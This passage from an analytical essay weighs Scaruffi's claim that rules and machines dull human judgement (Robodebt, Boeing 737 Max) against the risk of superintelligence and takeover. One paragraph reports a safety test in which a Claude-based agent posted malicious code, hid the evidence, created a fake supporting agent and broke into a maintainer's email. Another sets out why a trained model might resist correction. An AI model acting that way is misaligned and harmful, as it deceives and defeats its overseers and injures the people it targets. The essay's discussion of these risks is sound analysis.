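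Scaruffi thinks machines and procedures spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels at fault. His everyday example is a fast-food restaurant where one person takes the order, another takes the money and a third hands over the wrong meal. The manager apologises but can't say who made the mistake. He sees the same thing in drone strikes, where the programmer may never learn that a bug killed three children. He wonders whether people adopt new technology to be relieved of responsibility.

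### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a far more serious case, and it is well documented. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to claim back welfare payments. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the system took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and honestly claimed benefits for the other half therefore appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those without work. The government demanded the money unless the person could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

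In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts raised against some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion or more. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Much of this is what Scaruffi warned about. The system needed only division, not AI, and it worked as its designers intended. Officials had checked such discrepancies by hand, and the scheme removed most of that work. Some staff could see what was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2017, but the scheme went on for more than two years. Like the people in the cold room, she had kept her common sense but couldn't get anyone to act on it.

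Other findings fit Scaruffi's argument less well. The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way had no proper basis in the law. Officials who followed the rules would have stopped the scheme, so it is hard to blame Robodebt on too much respect for rules. Responsibility did not vanish either, since the commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for possible civil or criminal action. But that took years and a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, so someone who opened a debt letter in 2017 was in much the same position as Scaruffi's customer with the wrong meal.

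### The Boeing 737 Max

The web version of Scaruffi's chapter also mentions the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. He says the pilots couldn't find a way to counter an "intelligent" flight-control system that kept pushing the nose down.

That is broadly what happened, but it doesn't illustrate his point about machines that work perfectly. Indonesian investigators found in 2019 that the software in the first crash had acted on a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and deal with the problem, yet had left the system out of their manuals. In 2020 a US congressional committee also blamed Boeing's lack of openness and the aviation regulator's weak oversight. If the software counted as working perfectly given the data it received, so would the software behind almost any disaster caused by software.

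The day before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. Human judgement could still help, but Boeing relied on pilots to work out in a few minutes what nobody had told them. This supports a narrower complaint than Scaruffi's, that some designers rely on people to step in without giving them what they need to do so.

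### Tools or rules

A larger gap between this evidence and Scaruffi's argument is that most of the studies measure what happens when people use a tool, whereas his postscript says that rules make people stupid and that technology only helps to impose them. Drivers choose to use GPS, and the Polish doctors were free to ignore the marks on the screen. In the Turkish school, the chatbot with more restrictions did less harm to learning, which doesn't fit his view that restrictions are the problem. Robodebt and the thermostat do involve rules of a kind, but in both cases people still had their judgement and were unable to act on it.

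Testing the claim about rules would need a different experiment. An employer could randomly assign new clerks either to follow a fixed script for a year or to handle the same kinds of cases in their own way, then give both groups cases that no script covers. If the scripted group did worse, that would be better evidence for Scaruffi's claim than his encounters with officials, though it would apply only to clerks.

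## Whether this danger displaces the risk from superintelligence

If the experiment with the clerks supported Scaruffi, showing that a year of following scripts leaves people less able to think, the danger would not depend on machines being intelligent or hostile. How employers write procedures, how agencies treat exceptions and how long ministers will listen to an explanation would be much more important to watch than what the newest AI model can do. Scaruffi writes that "the last of my concerns is that machines may become too intelligent", and that the first is that human interactions might become too dumb. But the ranking also depends on how likely and how bad the danger from superintelligence is, and no study of clerks can settle that.

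### What Scaruffi wants people to fear instead

Critics who want less talk of extinction by AI usually want more talk of the harms that automated systems already cause, such as wrongful decisions, lost skills or unsafe products. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on how the public weighs risks, takes as its example a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

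In the 2016 edition, Scaruffi writes that the Singularity "distracts us from the real world", by which he means climate change, dwindling resources, epidemics and nuclear war. He treats these as threats to human survival, and says humans may go extinct before they produce "a single decent artificial intelligence". So he doesn't object to worrying about extinction, but thinks people have picked the wrong cause.

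Scaruffi argues that anyone who believes in the Singularity should believe far more strongly that the climate is in danger. He reasons that the science behind the climate forecasts also gave us the polio vaccine, whereas the Singularity relies on a field "whose main achievement has been to win board games". That was a fair challenge to his friends in Silicon Valley, but AI's record now goes well beyond board games. The reliability of climate science also doesn't mean that warming would kill everyone, since a reliable science can predict terrible damage short of extinction. He was right to worry about epidemics, though. Four years before Covid-19, he named coronaviruses as possibly worse than the viruses behind earlier pandemics.

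One passage in the same chapter fits badly with his calm about AI. He imagines machines that can replace people in every task and mine ten or a hundred times faster than human miners. They multiply, improve and use up the Earth's resources within a few years. This is an existential risk that requires no malice from the machines, and many AI pessimists would recognise it. Scaruffi gives no reason to think such machines would be safe. He is unafraid because he thinks "we are not even remotely close" to having truly intelligent ones.

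Unlike many critics of present-day AI, he also plays down job losses. In the 2016 preface, he calls the fear of them "a wild exaggeration" and expects smarter machines to create more jobs, and better-paid ones. Scaruffi's notes from interviews with a Chinese magazine, in *Humankind 2.0* (Scaruffi, 2016), cite a Deloitte study of England and Wales which found that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed since 1871. The study is good evidence about machines that did part of a worker's job, but weaker evidence about machines that could also do the new jobs.

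### The 2023 slides

Scaruffi prepared a talk about ChatGPT five months after its release in November 2022. In the slides, *Generative A.I. in Context*, Scaruffi (2023) says that large language models can be dangerous "precisely because they are not intelligent", and because intelligent humans can manipulate them. He explains that developers had trained ChatGPT to imitate how people use words, so it produced text that looked accurate whether or not it was, and falsehoods are more believable when they are well written. He thought disinformation from troll farms could become the top threat to democratic institutions and that chatbots could make it much worse, though he added that they might also help people check facts.

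This extends his older argument about gullibility, and it was a reasonable description of the chatbots of early 2023. One slide, headed "The extreme view", presents the opposite worry, that language models have unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable properties that nobody designed. It compares building them to "gain of function" research, in which biologists give a virus new abilities to study it. The slides don't rebut this directly, but move on to an open letter about AI and ways of regulating it.

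Scaruffi comes close to answering this question in the last part, on philosophy. He says that the AI of his generation was meant to be an abstract intelligence without human weaknesses, and it never worked. The new kind works because it learns from humans, but it also inherits their weaknesses, so it is "(at best) equal to us". He adds that ChatGPT "does only one thing, it talks". If it can do no evil that humans cannot, he would worry more about humans, who have bodies and can act on their words.

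Both points are now out of date, because AI has since proved theorems that no human had proved, and agents now act as well as talk. Scaruffi also asks in the slides how many drivers had lost their jobs after more than $100 billion of investment in self-driving cars. He implies that few or none had, but that answer is less certain now that robotaxis are in service.

Scaruffi is more hopeful about people in the slides than in the book. He calls ChatGPT "a challenge to improve human intelligence" and expects human intelligence to evolve in response, as it has always done when its surroundings changed. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that human intelligence is imploding. He gives no mechanism for the improvement, and the Turkish pupils who relied on a chatbot showed no such improvement.

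### The case for fearing capable machines

People who fear superintelligence can accept that stupid machines do harm. Their argument starts with how developers train AI. Developers reward a model for scoring well, but the score, whether a person or a program gives it, is only a substitute for what they want. The model may learn to pursue the score itself, or some other aim that happened to coincide with high scores. People may notice the difference while they can still check the model's work, but they may miss it once the model is much more capable than they are. A model with an aim of its own also has a reason to avoid correction, even if it has no hostility toward people, because correction would interfere with that aim.

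Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, named after the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Hinton both regard the method as a temporary fix. Christiano gave the example of a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people got in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user who supported the request, and broke into the email of the person who maintained the code.

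A human fraudster could have done all of this, so the incident doesn't quite meet Scaruffi's test of an evil beyond human powers. But a human fraudster has to want to commit fraud, whereas on Christiano's account an agent arrived at it as a way to complete a task.

In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process or soon afterwards. He puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible. A few days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within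 a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives a lower figure over a longer period. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports his estimate for the next ten years. He also says that current risks are low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. He took a similar position a year earlier, posting as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. Hubinger could therefore agree with Scaruffi about nearly every machine now in use and still disagree with him about the risk.

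Nobody can calculate these probabilities, and Christiano's depend heavily on how fast companies choose to go. Other researchers expect slower progress. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI improves itself so quickly that it beats every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), puts the chance above 50%. They disagreed about how well AIs would treat humans they far outnumbered and outthought, and about how reassuring it is that today's models are mostly nice. But they agreed that their odds didn't differ hugely, and that society needs a workable plan either way.

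Erdil is sceptical of short timelines, but his view still differs greatly from Scaruffi's. A clerk who is 35 today would be 49 in 2040.

### Ranking the two dangers

Robodebt shows that a crude system can ruin lives, but it doesn't make harm from a capable system any less likely, just as deaths from car crashes don't make nuclear war less likely. Scaruffi can rank superintelligence last only by relying on his other premise, that it is remote. That premise was defensible in 2016 but is much harder to defend now. This weakens his ranking, but not his claim that people are becoming more like machines.

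Scaruffi would also have to compare how bad a loss of skills would be with how bad human extinction would be. People who have forgotten how to navigate can relearn it, and the next generation can live without it. Extinction is permanent, so even a modest chance of it could outweigh a near-certain loss of skills. Scaruffi thinks short attention spans could lead to something equally bad, but he gives no probability for it.

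Experts don't rank the risks as Scaruffi does, but they don't agree on another ranking either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category nearest to Scaruffi's worry, came eighth. It came 20th for severity, as rated by people with expertise in that risk. Five years is a short time to lose a skill, so the survey may slightly understate the danger he describes.

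The two dangers may also add to each other. Field quotes Hinton comparing human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. If rules and machines also make supervisors less attentive and less willing to use their judgement, a takeover becomes more likely. Someone who accepts Scaruffi's claim that people are becoming machine-like, but not his view on the timing of superintelligence, therefore has more reason to worry about superintelligence than before.

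### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Scaruffi could still be right that talk of superintelligence takes attention from more urgent problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the usual version of this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third ran in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in style.

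Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
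|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*Results from Hoes and Gilardi. A small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce so large an effect.*

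Only one of the six effects is in the direction of distraction. It is the largest of the six and just misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But it did not appear again in the third experiment, which was bigger. People in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Participants in the experiments read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. The experiments also measured what the public worries about, not where governments and foundations spend their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly says that the results count against the simple explanation that individuals get distracted, but leave open questions about agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that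 influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

None of this tests Scaruffi's own version, because the ratings cover only things AI might do, while he is worried about climate change and nuclear war. He also complains that AI's promises won funding at the expense of other disciplines. He would rather have had the Superconducting Super-Collider, a particle accelerator that the American government cancelled in 1993, than Apple's assistant Siri. But he doesn't show that AI took the accelerator's money, which someone could test by following research budgets.

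*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the usual charge that warnings about extinction distract people from current harms. It suggests that ChatGPT brought investment into AI, which then increased fear of extinction, so the fear may not have caused the hype. It accepts that a warning could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms. By the same standard, a book that explicitly plays down the risk from superintelligence could distract people from that risk.

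### Losing control without a takeover

Some researchers think ordinary institutions and incentives could lead to an existential catastrophe, in which case the two worries would partly overlap. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose their influence over society even without a sudden leap in AI or overtly hostile machines.

They argue that companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to take some account of what people want. As AI does more of this work better and more cheaply, employers have a reason to replace people, and any who refuse may lose to competitors. States that draw their revenue from machines have less reason to keep citizens content. Whoever gains the wealth can use it to influence laws and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway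 Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of this in which people end up out of work and unable to afford what they need to survive.

Much of this resembles Scaruffi's argument, in which nobody intends the outcome either and people bring it about by making sensible savings. But Kulveit and colleagues assume far more capable machines than he does, good enough to replace people across most of the economy. Their argument also doesn't require people to become less intelligent, since even a nation of excellent thinkers could lose its influence if nobody needed its work. And Scaruffi rejects the step their argument depends on, because he expects smarter machines to create more and better jobs. If he is right, people keep their bargaining power and the process hardly gets started.

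In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes suddenly, with an "accumulative" one, which does not require superintelligence. In the second kind, smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold. Each one leaves society less able to withstand the next, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. Even a system as simple as Robodebt might contribute by destroying trust in government.

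This is closer to Scaruffi, who reasons the same way about pollution when he warns that toxic substances may combine into something "more lethal than the sum of its parts". The same reasoning could apply to the algorithmic bureaucracies he describes, but he is more interested in how they affect the minds of the people inside them, while Kasirzadeh is concerned with whether the whole system can still recover.

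*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while society comes under strain. This objection seems stronger against *Gradual Disempowerment*, because mass unemployment would leave companies with fewer customers, and angry voters might stop the process while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim the process is unstoppable, but they think stopping it would take international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

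Kasirzadeh's argument could still hold if AI progress stopped, since existing systems can do plenty of damage. The difficulty is the threshold at which accumulated damage becomes an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, holds that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment, not a series of events that are bad in sum. His definition may be too narrow, because a slow collapse can be as permanent as a sudden one. But societies have recovered from plagues, famines and world wars, so Kasirzadeh has to explain why they couldn't recover from this. The threshold would also be hard to recognise before it was crossed, especially for decision makers who give each problem twenty minutes.
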